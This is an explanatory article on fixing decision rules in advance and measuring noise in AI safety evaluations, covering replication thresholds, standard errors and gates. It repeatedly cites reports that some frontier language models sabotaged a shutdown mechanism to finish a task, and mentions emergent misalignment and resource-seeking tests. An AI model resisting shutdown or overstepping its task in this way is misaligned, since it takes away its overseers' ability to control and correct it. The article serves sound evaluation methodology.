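# Pre-registered decision rules for unexpected results in AI safety experiments

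## What a decision rule fixed in advance is, and what it guards against

A pre-registered decision rule states what researchers will do for each possible outcome of an experiment. They write it down before they see the results, with a date that others can verify. In AI safety, most of these experiments test how a language model behaves, such as whether it deceives its users, helps with dangerous requests or resists shutdown. These tests quite often produce unexpected results, and the rule specifies whether the team will then collect more data, search for a fault, change a conclusion or publish the result as it stands. Clinical researchers and psychologists have used such rules for years, and AI researchers began to discuss adopting them around 2019.

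In a shutdown test, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave language models a simple task on a machine that might shut down before they finished. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to complete the task. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a replication on one model, OpenAI's o4-mini. The replication used Palisade's public code and ran each condition 100 times, compared with Palisade's 1,000.

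Suppose a re-run of this kind finds 6% resistance where the original found 15% (the figures are only an illustration). The team can report the lower figure in the paper. It can run the test again, because with 100 runs chance alone can move a rate of 15% by several points. Or it can look for a bug, and plausible bugs are easy to imagine. For example, in the scoring logic that BlueDot describes, "Correct" marks runs in which the model bypassed the shutdown, so anyone who reads the label in its ordinary sense gets the result backwards.

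Each option makes sense in some circumstances, but there is a problem when a team chooses according to the result it hoped for. A team that set out to confirm Palisade's finding will dislike the 6%, check the prompts and the scorer, and probably find a fault, since there is nearly always one. A team that thought the original claim overblown has no reason to look, and will write up a failed replication straight away. If the re-run had come out at 14%, the second team would have been the one looking for faults while the first published.

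Checking only unwelcome results for faults can distort the record even if nobody cheats. Suppose 100 teams re-run a test of a behaviour whose true rate has not changed, and faults lower the measured rate for ten teams and raise it for another ten. If every team hopes to confirm the behaviour, the ten with low results look for the fault and fix it, while the ten with high results publish without checking. The literature then contains ten inflated figures and no deflated ones to offset them.

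*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in ordinary machine learning. A researcher runs a finished model on test data that she should use only once, and gets a lower accuracy than she expected. She suspects that the model has overfitted (learned the noise in its training examples), so she adds a correction, retrains the model and tests it again on the same data. The new accuracy is presumably higher, but it is no longer an unbiased estimate of how the model will do on fresh data.

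### Choices that remain open after the data arrive

Methodologists use the term *researcher degrees of freedom* for the choices a team can still make once results start coming in, such as which outcome to report, which cases to drop, which metric to use and which baseline to beat. Hofman and colleagues give an example from earlier work on how far posts spread on social media. If the researcher asks whether a post will get at least ten re-posts, a model can reach an accuracy close to 100%, because few posts get that many. If she asks how many re-posts it will get, the model explains about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both questions and published only the first result would report a success that depends mostly on the choice of question.

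*Optional stopping* means collecting data until the results agree with the hypothesis the researcher prefers. Repeated attempts raise the chance of a false alarm. When there is no effect, a statistical test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty. A team that tries *k* independent variations of an experiment then gets at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.95^*k*, which is 40% for ten variations and 64% for twenty.

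Preregistration settles these choices in advance. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) describes the usual procedure. Before starting, researchers enter their hypotheses, design and analysis plan on a website that timestamps the entry, and then follow the plan as closely as they can. They may depart from it if they list the changes in the final report and give their reasons. An analysis they fixed before seeing the data is *confirmatory*, and one they chose afterwards is *exploratory*. Exploratory analysis is legitimate, but it produces a hypothesis that still has to be tested and cannot count as the test.

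The measured size of an effect can depend heavily on whether researchers choose their test questions before or after seeing the results. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the models in their study gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions picked afterwards for "showcasing interesting behavior", but 6% of the time on 48 preregistered questions. Both sets show the effect, but the rates differ by a factor of more than three, and readers can see that gap only because the 48 questions were written before the results existed.

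### The parts of a decision rule

A preregistration in psychology mostly covers hypotheses and analyses. It may have little to say about the afternoon on which a number looks wrong. A decision rule covers that afternoon, and it needs four parts: the quantity that the team measures, the threshold, the action that follows when the quantity crosses it, and the person who decides whether it has. Teams use such rules to stop collecting data, to start an investigation, to give a verdict and to govern the report. For the shutdown replication they might look like this, again with illustrative numbers:

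| Use | Quantity measured | Threshold | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Completed runs per condition | 1,000 | End data collection | The experimenter |
| Investigate | Gap between new and published rate | 5 percentage points, up or down | Hold the paper and check the set-up | A colleague with no stake in the result |
| Give a verdict | Gap that remains once the set-up matches the original | 3 percentage points | Below it, "replicated"; otherwise, "not replicated" | Two authors, independently |
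| Report | Departures from the plan | One | List it in the paper, with the reason | The lead author |

The *trigger* is the outcome that requires the team to hold the paper and investigate. In the example it works in both directions, so a re-run at 21% would lead to the same search for faults as one at 9%. This directly corrects the lopsided debugging described above.

If a decision rule has no threshold, the team decides after the fact what counts as surprising. If it has no action, the team can still do as it likes after noticing a surprise. If it has no named person, the decision falls by default to the lead author, who usually cares most about the answer. AI developers use rules of the same form when they decide in advance what test result would make them hold back a model.

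### Why language-model experiments are especially exposed

A test on a language model may take only an afternoon, so researchers can repeat it after a disappointing result much more easily than they could repeat a large heart trial, which takes years. They can also run many trials, as in Palisade's study, which included more than 100,000 across thirteen models.

Nearly everything around the model can vary as well. Palisade's researchers found that resistance to shutdown depended on how strongly and clearly they worded the instruction to allow shutdown, and on where they put it. They were surprised that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives) than in the user's message. A team that chooses the wording and position after seeing results can therefore get quite different rates of resistance from one model.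 The team can also choose how to score resistance. BlueDot notes that Palisade's measure is slightly less strict than the one in a follow-up by Google DeepMind, so the same transcripts could give two different rates.

Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, point out that false positives are almost certain when researchers can search through enough hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. They also note that preregistration is limited because a plan commits the team to one combination of choices and leaves open whether the conclusion would hold under another. They therefore recommend a *multiverse analysis*, in which the researcher reports the results for every reasonable combination. A team can preregister this analysis too.

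It can also be hard to say when "in advance" ends. In a clinical trial the line is clear, because researchers can register the trial before they assign the first patient to a treatment. With language models, the test questions are often public already, and the team has probably been experimenting with the model for weeks. Because models are easy to re-run, the team can reduce this problem by exploring freely, writing down its rules and then collecting fresh runs under them. A heart researcher with one set of patients cannot do this.

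### What binding plans did in medicine and psychology

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, recomputed the main results of 55 large heart disease trials of drugs and dietary supplements. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) funded all of them, and each had direct costs above $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. All 25 later teams had declared their outcomes on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, before publication, and none of the earlier teams had.

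Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant positive effect on some cardiovascular measure other than the declared one. Kaplan and Irvin argue that if the teams had been free to name their main outcome at the end, the later record might have looked much like the earlier one.

This is suggestive but not proof. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations. Placebo comparisons were about as common before 2000 as after (60% and 64%), and a preference among journals for positive results would have pushed the figures the other way. But ordinary care for heart patients had also improved, which left a new drug less to add, and the institute had taken a more direct part in running the trials. They could not rule out either explanation. Because all the trials after 2000 in this sample were registered and none of the earlier ones were, anything else that changed around 2000 could also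 explain the result, and Kaplan and Irvin say that their design does not allow causal conclusions.

About half of the earlier trials also measured intermediate quantities such as artery width, blood pressure or weight, while most of the later ones counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events. This shift probably explains little of the drop. In a rough sorting of the trials that Kaplan and Irvin list, about half of the earlier trials that counted deaths or clinical events found a benefit, compared with one of about twenty later ones.

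Psychologists went further with the *registered report*. A journal reviews the plan before the researchers run the study and, if it accepts the plan, promises to publish the results whatever they are. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared the 71 registered reports published in psychology by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. Of the ordinary papers, 96% reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports. Researchers often use registered reports to repeat earlier studies, which might fail for reasons unrelated to the format, but according to the paper's preprint, the figures were still 96% and 50% when direct replications were excluded.

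Self-selection weakens this comparison, because authors choose the format and a researcher who half expects a null result gains most from a promise to publish it. The format also combines a plan with early peer review and that promise, so we cannot tell from the comparison which of them matters.

van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, come closer to isolating the plan. They left registered reports out, took 193 psychology studies with an ordinary preregistration and matched each to a similar study without one. The share of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. The preregistered studies did have larger samples (a median of 216 against 116) and more often justified their sample size with a calculation of statistical power. Self-selection clouds this comparison too, as van den Akker and colleagues acknowledge,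 and because they counted many results per paper their percentages do not line up with Scheel's. Still, anyone who expected the filing of a plan to cut positive results by half has to explain a difference of one point in the wrong direction.

This may be partly because researchers file plans and then stray from them. *The Uptake of Preregistration*, a survey of sports science, reports that more than two-thirds of preregistered studies contained a hypothesis that was not in the registered plan. It also reports that preregistered studies supported their hypotheses only negligibly less often than studies that were not preregistered.

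Parapsychology offers a cleaner test because we have a fairly good idea of the right answer. If telepathy and the like do not exist, about 5% of tests at the usual threshold should come out significant by chance. In the 1970s, a parapsychology journal accepted some papers on the basis of their plans. *Registered reports*, an analysis of that journal, found that 8.4% of tests were significant in the papers accepted in advance (11 of 131) and 28.4% in the others (66 of 232). The first figure is statistically compatible with chance, and the second is well above it. Here too, authors chose whether to submit their plans in advance, so the comparison is still not randomized.

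A plan probably helps a team that tests AI systems to the extent that somebody holds the team to it. Positive results were much rarer when a journal had committed to publishing a study before its results were known, but the evidence is mixed for plans that researchers merely filed.

### The argument in language research

Van Miltenburg and colleagues proposed preregistration for natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies language models. They searched the field's main archive of papers and found four that mentioned it. They drafted questions for researchers to answer before an experiment, about hypotheses, measures, settings, data and analysis, and further questions for when people read through a system's errors. They also urged NLP journals to offer registered reports. They conceded that a plan leaves gaps, because nobody foresees every outcome, and that it cannot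 stop someone determined to cheat from "preregistering" a study that has already run.

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) is a dialogue between two invented philosophers, the sceptical Socart and Zeny, who defends preregistration. Socart's main complaint is that preregistration stifles exploration. He cites a 2019 study of a multilingual model which found, among other things, that knowledge passed most easily between languages of similar structure, and he asks how the researchers could have foreseen which dimensions would matter. Zeny replies that they could have defined the search space beforehand, or called the work exploratory and registered nothing. Socart objects that if preregistration becomes a badge of honour, supervisors will steer their students towards safe, confirmatory projects. Zeny would welcome that, which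 does not really answer Socart's concern about exploration.

Some of the other objections bear directly on unexpected results:

- Researchers can peek at the data, register only the hypothesis that already looks good and so record a "post-diction". Zeny's answer is to register before collecting data. Socart points out that most NLP papers reuse existing datasets.
- A negative result takes more work than a positive one. To show that a technique helps, one success will do; to show that it does not help, a researcher has to try every reasonable implementation. A plan does nothing to shorten that list.
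- People who have gone on record with a prediction may defend it harder, and so fiddle more with the analysis when the first results go against them.

The last objection has some force against a plan that registers only a hypothesis. It has much less against a plan that also fixes what happens when the hypothesis fails, because a trigger and a stopping rule forbid exactly that fiddling. The complaint about exploration is weaker for a similar reason, since researchers can write a rule for surprises without foreseeing the finding. They only have to say how large a gap will count as a surprise. Hofman and colleagues offer a further compromise, in which researchers register the problem and the measures before training a model, then register again before they touch the test data, and can experiment in between.

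Søgaard and colleagues propose requiring preregistration only for confirmatory work on applications where society can tolerate little risk. They argue that most errors in NLP waste computing time and working hours, and that other researchers soon correct them. That poorly describes errors in tests that developers use to judge whether a model is safe to release. By the paper's own criterion, such tests should be preregistered.

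Aaron Scher's *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* sketches a registry of research protocols, with an attached journal that would guarantee publication whatever the result. The registry would spare people from repeating failed ideas, and automated researchers might one day use the negative results to forecast how AI systems will behave. Scher also lists drawbacks. A failed experiment provides almost no information unless someone competent ran it, so the registry would need reviewers, who may have better uses for their time. Some safety work stays private. Including hazardous research would draw attention to it, but leaving it out may create a visible gap that shows a novice where to look. Scher concluded that the registry did not seem "a very good idea" and preferred cheaper steps, such as small grants for writing up negative results.

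Nearly all of these drawbacks come from running a shared institution that has to recruit, review and publish. A single team can avoid most of them by writing down its thresholds before a run and keeping the dated file private until the paper comes out. But it also gives up most of what Scher wanted from a registry, because a team that never publishes leaves no public record of what it tried.

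## Measuring the noise before setting a threshold

The five-point trigger in the shutdown example works only if repeated sets of runs of an unchanged test usually give rates within five points of each other, which depends partly on the number of runs. Suppose the true rate of resistance is 15% and only chance separates two sets of runs. If a team compares 100 new runs with 1,000 old ones, as BlueDot did, the two rates will differ by five points or more roughly one time in five, and the team will often look for faults that do not exist. With 1,000 runs in each set, a gap that large appears in about two of every thousand comparisons.

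The *noise floor* is how much a measurement varies when nobody has changed anything on purpose. A trigger below the noise floor fires more or less at random, and one far above it may miss real changes. The noise floor matters just as much for a *gate*, a check that a study must pass before its next stage may run. If noise alone makes the gate impossible to pass, failing it provides no evidence about the question the team wanted to study. The calculations above underestimate the noise because they count only one source of it.

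### Where the variation comes from

A language model usually picks each word at random from several likely ones, so it may resist shutdown in one run and comply in the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise. Wang separates it from data noise, which arises because a test contains only some of the questions that it could have contained. The two add up:

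total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

If two deterministic models score 50 and 52 on a test of 100 true-or-false questions, re-running the test will give the same scores every time. But a new set of 100 questions could easily reverse their order, because each model's score has a standard deviation of about five across such sets. A team that measures noise only by re-running the same questions will miss this variation.

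Wang measured both kinds of noise across more than a hundred thousand pairs of models. When a team compares two models question by question, prediction noise is usually the larger part, so averaging several answers to each question helps a good deal. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points to reach significance if the team compares only their overall scores. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

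In many safety tests, a second language model, the judge, labels each answer and adds errors of its own. Jerry Kaplan (2026) measured the size of these errors in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. The study fine-tuned two small open models on harmful medical advice to see whether they would then misbehave on other subjects. Kaplan had every version of each model answer every question twice and compared the two sets of answers. The true difference between the sets is zero, so any gap is noise. Across 40 versions, a typical gap was about 3 percentage points on questions about whether a model seeks more resources than its task needs.

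Little of this noise came from the judge. When it labeled 600 replies a second time, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and it accounted for 2 to 16% of the variability in the comparisons. A better judge would therefore have added little precision, while more questions would have added a lot. However, relabeling tests only consistency, so it would not detect a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

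The server that runs the model is another source of noise. Kaplan's readings of one unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between server instances. Providers process requests that arrive together in one batch. The size of the batch can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and because it rounds as it goes, an identical request may produce very slightly different numbers at a busy moment. Occasionally this changes which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too. In an analysis quoted by Willison (2025), the company Thinking Machines Lab names varying load, and hence batch size, as the main reason endpoints give different outputs for identical requests. Setting the temperature (the control for randomness in word choice) to zero does not prevent this.

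### An audit in which the measuring model failed

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, describe a research programme that never got past the stage of checking its measuring instrument. They wanted to know whether one model, the observer, could predict from the first part of a written solution whether the final answer would be correct. Another model wrote four candidate solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. Zhu and Zhang showed the observer the first quarter, half, three quarters and all of each solution, and recorded the probability it gave that the answer would be correct. They had set checks in advance that the observer had to pass before they could interpret these probabilities.

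For the ranking gate, Zhu and Zhang measured a tenth of the points again within the same session and compared how the observer ranked the four candidates each time. They required a median rank correlation of at least 0.90, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.400, and 29 of the 31 groups they could score fell below the threshold.

A later campaign used a different task, in which the observer ranked ten candidates at once. Zhu and Zhang waited at least 24 hours and then repeated 100 requests byte for byte. The replay gate required at least 99% of the rankings to match exactly, but only 78 of the 100 did.

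The logs showed no sign of a fault, so a team that checked only the logs would have declared both runs sound. All 3,312 calls in the ranking campaign and all 100 replays received a response, with no retries. The replayed requests matched the plan exactly, and the model name and the other details that the provider returned stayed constant.

The ranking gate failed mainly because the observer gave some candidates almost identical probabilities. Those probabilities were steady, with a median change of 0.007 between repeats, well inside the permitted 0.03. But the smallest gap between neighbouring candidates in a group was typically about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so even tiny fluctuations could reorder them, and 12 of 32 groups contained exact ties. The task design produced these near-ties, because about 78% of the candidate solutions were correct and only 16% of the problems had both right and wrong candidates.

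More data would probably not have helped. Zhu and Zhang simulated a design that replaced each probability with up to 500 separate yes-or-no answers, which would have taken 748,000 calls. It did not pass the gate in any of 500 simulations.

### What caused the replays to differ

Zhu and Zhang first called the replay failure "overnight drift", implying that the provider had changed something during the 24 hours. They then sent the same 100 requests five times a day on two days and compared every pair of rounds. Median agreement was 0.805 between rounds on the same day and 0.800 between rounds on different days. They had decided beforehand that a difference below 0.03 would mean the extra day had no noticeable effect, so they withdrew the overnight explanation.

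A repeat over five more days gave almost the same comparison, 0.815 and 0.810. However, the medians for single days ranged from 0.780 to 0.825, and nothing in Zhu and Zhang's records predicted which day would be worst. A pilot on one good afternoon can therefore underestimate the noise.

Changing provider did not solve the problem either. Median same-day agreement was 0.879 for DeepSeek, 0.850 for OpenAI, 0.775 for Qwen and 0.740 for Mistral. DeepSeek and OpenAI, but not Qwen or Mistral, returned a "fingerprint" that is supposed to identify the system behind an answer, but it did not help predict agreement. OpenAI's fingerprint took 19 values in one day, and pairs of answers with the same fingerprint agreed slightly less often than pairs with different ones. About 12% of DeepSeek's rankings changed even though its fingerprint stayed the same.

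Zhu and Zhang also drew on a test of a model on a private server, using software designed to keep batch size from affecting the result. When the server was quiet, repeated passes disagreed on 1.3% of the well-formed rankings. With eight other streams of requests running, they disagreed on 10.8%. Load can therefore cause roughly as much instability as was seen at the commercial providers. The test does not establish that load was the cause there, because outsiders cannot see how busy those servers were.

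The paper is a preprint, and its numbers do not transfer directly to safety tests. The near-ties came from one family of arithmetic problems, and an exact ranking of ten items is much more fragile than a yes-or-no label like the one Kaplan's judge gave. Zhu and Zhang disclose that they fixed part of the second campaign's plan after seeing two development results, although they had set the 0.99 gate before the replay began.

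Zhu and Zhang's criticism of their own procedure applies to other experiments too. They fixed both thresholds before anyone had measured how well the observer agreed with itself, and neither threshold could be reached. They estimate that a pilot of about a thousand calls, roughly 2% of the 52,988 request attempts the programme made, would have shown this.

### Why exact-match gates magnify small noise

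A ranking of ten candidates contains 45 pairs, and one swapped pair makes the ranking count as changed. In the 100 replays, the observer kept the order of 4,436 out of 4,500 pairs, an agreement of 0.986. It kept the same top candidate 95 times and the complete ranking 78 times. If swaps occurred independently, 0.986^45, or 53%, of the rankings would have stayed intact. The actual figure was 78% because swaps tended to occur together in the same rankings.

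Safety tests can have the same problem without any ranking. Suppose a team re-runs 50 scenarios and requires the same verdict on every one. If each verdict repeats 98.5% of the time, independently of the others, all 50 will match in only 47% of re-runs.

With three agreement figures available, someone who picked the measure after seeing the replays could have reported 95% or 98.6% and called the observer stable. The plan should therefore specify a measure that matches the claim. The gate should test the top candidate if the conclusion depends only on that candidate, or the overall rate of misbehaviour if the conclusion depends on that rate.

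When a study needs the whole ranking, the team can ask for it a fixed number of times, *k*, and order the candidates by their average position. Zhu and Zhang simulated this using the noise level they had measured. Two independent averaged rankings matched exactly 94% of the time with *k* = 3, 98% with *k* = 5 and 99.9% with *k* = 9. The team must choose *k* and the averaging method before the run and keep every answer, because repeating the call until two answers agree, or dropping an answer that disagrees, reintroduces optional stopping.

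Averaging repeated calls reduces noise but does not remove a bias that all the calls share. In an early version of the ranking test, the observer answered with one of two letters, A or B, which stood for "correct" and "incorrect". When Zhu and Zhang swapped the meanings of the letters, the order of the candidates tended to reverse, with a median correlation of −0.63. They therefore asked every question under both labellings and averaged the two readings.

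### Standard errors for repeated runs on the same items

Safety evaluators often run each scenario many times, and it is tempting to treat every run as an independent piece of evidence. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas that avoid this mistake. If a test has *n* independent questions and the model answers each one *K* times, the standard error of the average score is:

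SE = √[(*V* + *W*/*K*) / *n*]

Here *V* is the variance between questions in their true average scores, and *W* is the average variance between answers to the same question. A larger *K* shrinks only the *W* term. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, two answers per question cut the variance of the estimate by a third compared with one answer, and four cut it by half. More answers can never cut it by more than two thirds, so any larger reduction requires more questions.

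Suppose that the 1,000 runs in the shutdown example consist of 50 scenarios with 20 runs each, that the overall rate is 15%, and that the scenarios' own rates have a standard deviation of 20 points. Then *V* is 0.04 and *W* is 0.0875, and the standard error depends on what the team wants to know:

| What the calculation assumes or estimates | Variance used | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 runs are independent | 0.15 × 0.85 / 1,000 | 1.1 points |
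| The rate on these 50 scenarios | *W* / 1,000 | 0.9 points |
| The rate on scenarios of this kind in general | (*V* + *W*/20) / 50 | 3.0 points |

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), describes a choice between two measures of accuracy. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, defines *benchmark accuracy* as performance on the fixed questions in a test and *generalized accuracy* as performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population.

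The right threshold for a trigger depends on whether the re-run uses the same scenarios. If the team re-runs the same 50, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of 1.3 points (0.9 × √2), so a five-point gap is well outside the sampling noise. If the re-run uses 50 fresh scenarios, the standard error rises to 4.2 points and chance produces a five-point gap almost a quarter of the time. Variation between servers or days adds to the noise in both cases.

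Scenarios are often related to each other too. A test may contain several questions about one passage, or one question in several wordings. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which take account of scores that rise and fall together within such a group:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(independent) + (1/*n*²) × Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*)

The sum runs over all pairs of different scores in the same cluster, counting each pair in both orders, and *s̄* is the overall average. If the scores in a cluster are unrelated, the extra term is close to zero. If they always agree, the whole cluster counts as a single observation. Miller found that accounting for clusters raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on real results for DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which asks the same maths problems in many languages.

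Repeated answers to one question also form a cluster. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, includes clustered errors for this reason. A mixed model instead estimates a separate baseline for every question. Keller and colleagues use one, as does *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which fits a baseline for each prompt because the same prompts recur across its conditions.

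A mixed model also helps a team decide whether to add questions or collect more answers to each one. NIST gives the example of two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On questions about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but varied more from question to question. On questions about whether arguments were logically valid, the pattern was reversed. More questions would therefore help most with the tables, and more answers per question would help most with the arguments.

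Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove randomness, unless the team wants to study the model at that setting. A zero temperature can alter the model's behaviour, and it can turn noise within questions into differences between questions, which averaging over repeated answers cannot remove. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the variance that remains after averaging.

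The standard error of a difference also determines the smallest effect that a test can reliably detect. A test with the usual 5% false-alarm rate will detect an effect 80% of the time if the effect is about 2.8 standard errors. With 30 questions in six wordings each, Kaplan could detect shifts of about 3 points in a model that gave the desired answer about 95% of the time. For models whose answers were more mixed, the smallest detectable shift was about 6.5 to 11 points. Halving the detectable shift takes four times as many questions. If a team sets a three-point threshold for a test that can reliably detect only effects of ten points or more, it will mostly record "no change" even when the model has shifted by three points.

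### From a pilot to a frozen gate

Zhu and Zhang recommend a pilot, then a simulation, and only then a fixed threshold. For a safety test, the steps would be roughly these:

1. Run the unchanged model at least twice on a set of items, with the settings and endpoint planned for the main study, and spread the runs over several days. Include some cases with a known difference, to check that the test can detect one. Kaplan did this with models trained on known shares of harmful advice.
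2. Estimate the noise floor from the gaps between repeats, in the same units as the gate. If the gate applies to an average of five calls, measure how much averages of five vary. Check as well how far apart the items or models are that the test has to distinguish.
3. Simulate the gate many times, once for an instrument that works well enough and once for one that does not. Zhu and Zhang suggest that the good instrument should pass at least 90% of the time and the bad one at most 10%.
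4. Freeze the threshold, the number of runs, the measure and the treatment of invalid answers, and then start the main run.

The simulation produces the gate's *operating characteristic*, the probability of passing for each possible true state of the thing being checked. For a simple gate the team can calculate it directly. If each of *n* replays matches with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the gate requires at least *m* matches, then:

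P(pass) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *pⁱ* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for *i* from *m* to *n*

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* replays out of *n*. With 100 replays, the formula gives these chances of passing:

| True agreement | Gate of 99 in 100 | Gate of 75 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | practically 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | practically 0 | 16% |
| 0.80 | about 5 in a billion | 91% |
| 0.95 | 4% | over 99.9% |
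| 0.99 | 74% | over 99.9% |

Zhu and Zhang's replay gate had practically no chance of passing at the agreement they later measured, which was about 0.80. Even an observer with a true agreement of exactly 0.99 would have failed it about a quarter of the time, because the threshold did not allow for chance variation.

A gate of 75 would have passed the actual observer about 91% of the time. But it would also pass an observer with a true agreement of 0.70 in 16% of cases, more than the suggested 10%. If the team needs to tell 0.80 from 0.70, it needs more replays. With 200 replays and a gate of 151, an observer at 0.80 would pass about 95% of the time and an observer at 0.70 about 5%.

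The formula assumes that the true agreement stays constant, but agreement moved between days in the audit. A pilot of 100 replays also has a standard error of about 4 points, so the team should try a range of plausible values for the true agreement. If the items come in related groups, the team should draw whole groups when it simulates.

### Does a pilot let the team tune the threshold?

A pilot can bring back the freedom that preregistration is meant to remove if it contains the comparison that the study is about. The team can look at the pilot data, pick a threshold that it knows it can meet and then call the threshold preregistered. For example, a team that has already seen its treatment reduce deception by six points can set the threshold at five.

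The remedy is to discard the pilot data and freeze the threshold before the main run. Kaplan's study shows why researchers should discard the data. Kaplan tested seven kinds of behaviour in a preliminary run and chose the two that had shifted most clearly for the main experiments. Kaplan then wrote new questions for both and reported only the results from those. Self-interest, one of the two, had dropped by about 18 points in the preliminary run, but it dropped by 12 on the new questions. The preliminary estimate was very uncertain, and effects selected because they looked large normally shrink somewhat when measured again. Pooling the two runs would have carried part of the exaggeration into the result.

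A team can limit the temptation further by running pilots that only compare the unchanged model with itself. These pilots measure the test's noise without showing whether the treatment works, so the team can set a trigger just outside the range of that noise without knowing which side of the trigger the main result will fall on.

The team still risks lowering a gate until its instrument can pass. An observer that agrees with itself 80% of the time can pass a gate of 75 in 100, but may be useless for a study that needs every ranking to be right. The pilot can show which thresholds are attainable, but how strict a threshold needs to be depends on the claim. The same applies to the equivalence margin, the largest difference the team will treat as no difference. Kaplan planned the experiments with a working margin of five points but did not fix it before the measurements, so it is a reference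 point, not a preregistered test.

When no threshold is both attainable and strict enough, the team should change the test by adding questions, averaging more calls or moving to a server it controls, then run the pilot again. It should also rerun the unchanged model alongside the main run, as Kaplan did in every session, because the noise may have grown since the pilot.

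## Writing the trigger and the possible verdicts

A team that knows how much its measurement varies by chance can write a trigger. It can choose from several formulas, and the same data may set off the trigger under one but not another. The replication of Palisade's shutdown test is a useful example because its result falls close to the threshold under several of them.

### The two results

BlueDot's write-up cites Palisade's finding that o4-mini resisted shutdown in 23.4% of 1,000 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 20.9% to 26.1%. The replication found about 15% in 100 runs, with an interval of 8% to 22%. According to the write-up, the conditions matched, including the system prompt, which contained an instruction to allow a shutdown even if the task was unfinished. However, the replication was part of a one-week project in December 2025, about three months after Palisade reported its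 result, and OpenAI could have changed how it served the model in between.

The write-up concludes that the core finding replicated and that a gap of this size is "not unexpected" with so few runs. This reading is reasonable, but the write-up mentions no rule that the replicator chose beforehand, and someone who wanted the opposite conclusion could have found a respectable formula to support it.

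The calculations below treat the runs as independent and leave out the rest of the noise floor, which would widen every interval.

### Five kinds of trigger

The simplest rule is to investigate when the new result lies outside the original's confidence interval. The new result of 15% is well below the interval's lower limit of 20.9%, so under this rule the team would investigate. But the interval reflects only the uncertainty in the original study, not chance variation in the new runs. Spence and Stanley (2016), in *Prediction Interval*, simulated 50,000 pairs of studies that measured the same correlation and differed only by chance. When the original had 1,000 participants and the replication had 100, the original's 95% interval contained the new result only about 44% of the time. With samples of those sizes, a team using this rule would investigate more than half of its sound replications.

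A *prediction interval* allows for chance in both studies. Spence and Stanley give this formula for an average, where SD is the standard deviation in the original study and *t* is a constant close to 2:

original average ± *t* × √(SD²/*n*₁ + SD²/*n*₂)

For a rate *p*, SD² is *p*(1 − *p*), and with a sample as large as Palisade's, *t* is 1.96. The shutdown test therefore gives:

23.4% ± 1.96 × √[0.234 × 0.766 × (1/1,000 + 1/100)] = 23.4% ± 8.7 points

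The interval runs from 14.7% to 32.1%. The new result, 15 cases of resistance, lies just inside it, so the trigger does not fire, but 14 cases would have fired it. The team can work out the interval before the replication starts, because the calculation requires only the original result and the planned number of runs. The rule is weak when the original study was small. If Palisade had found 5 cases in 20 runs, the interval for 100 new runs would be 4% to 46%, and almost any result would count as consistent.

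A team can also test directly whether the difference is significant at the 5% level. The test divides the difference by its standard error, which textbooks calculate in two ways. One pools all the runs into a single rate, here 249 in 1,100, and gives a *p*-value of 0.056. The other keeps the two rates separate and gives 0.028. The trigger would fire only with the unpooled version, so a plan that specifies just "a significance test of the difference" would leave the outcome open.

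All of these rules test for a change. If a test detects none, there may have been no change, or the team may have had too few runs to detect it. Researchers often confuse the two. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of the articles he checked based that claim on a non-significant result.

An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The team names its equivalence margin and assumes that the true difference is at least that large until the data rule it out. The usual method is *two one-sided tests* (TOST). The team claims equivalence only if one test rejects a fall as large as the margin and the other rejects a rise as large as the margin. With each test at the 5% level, this means the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie inside the margin.

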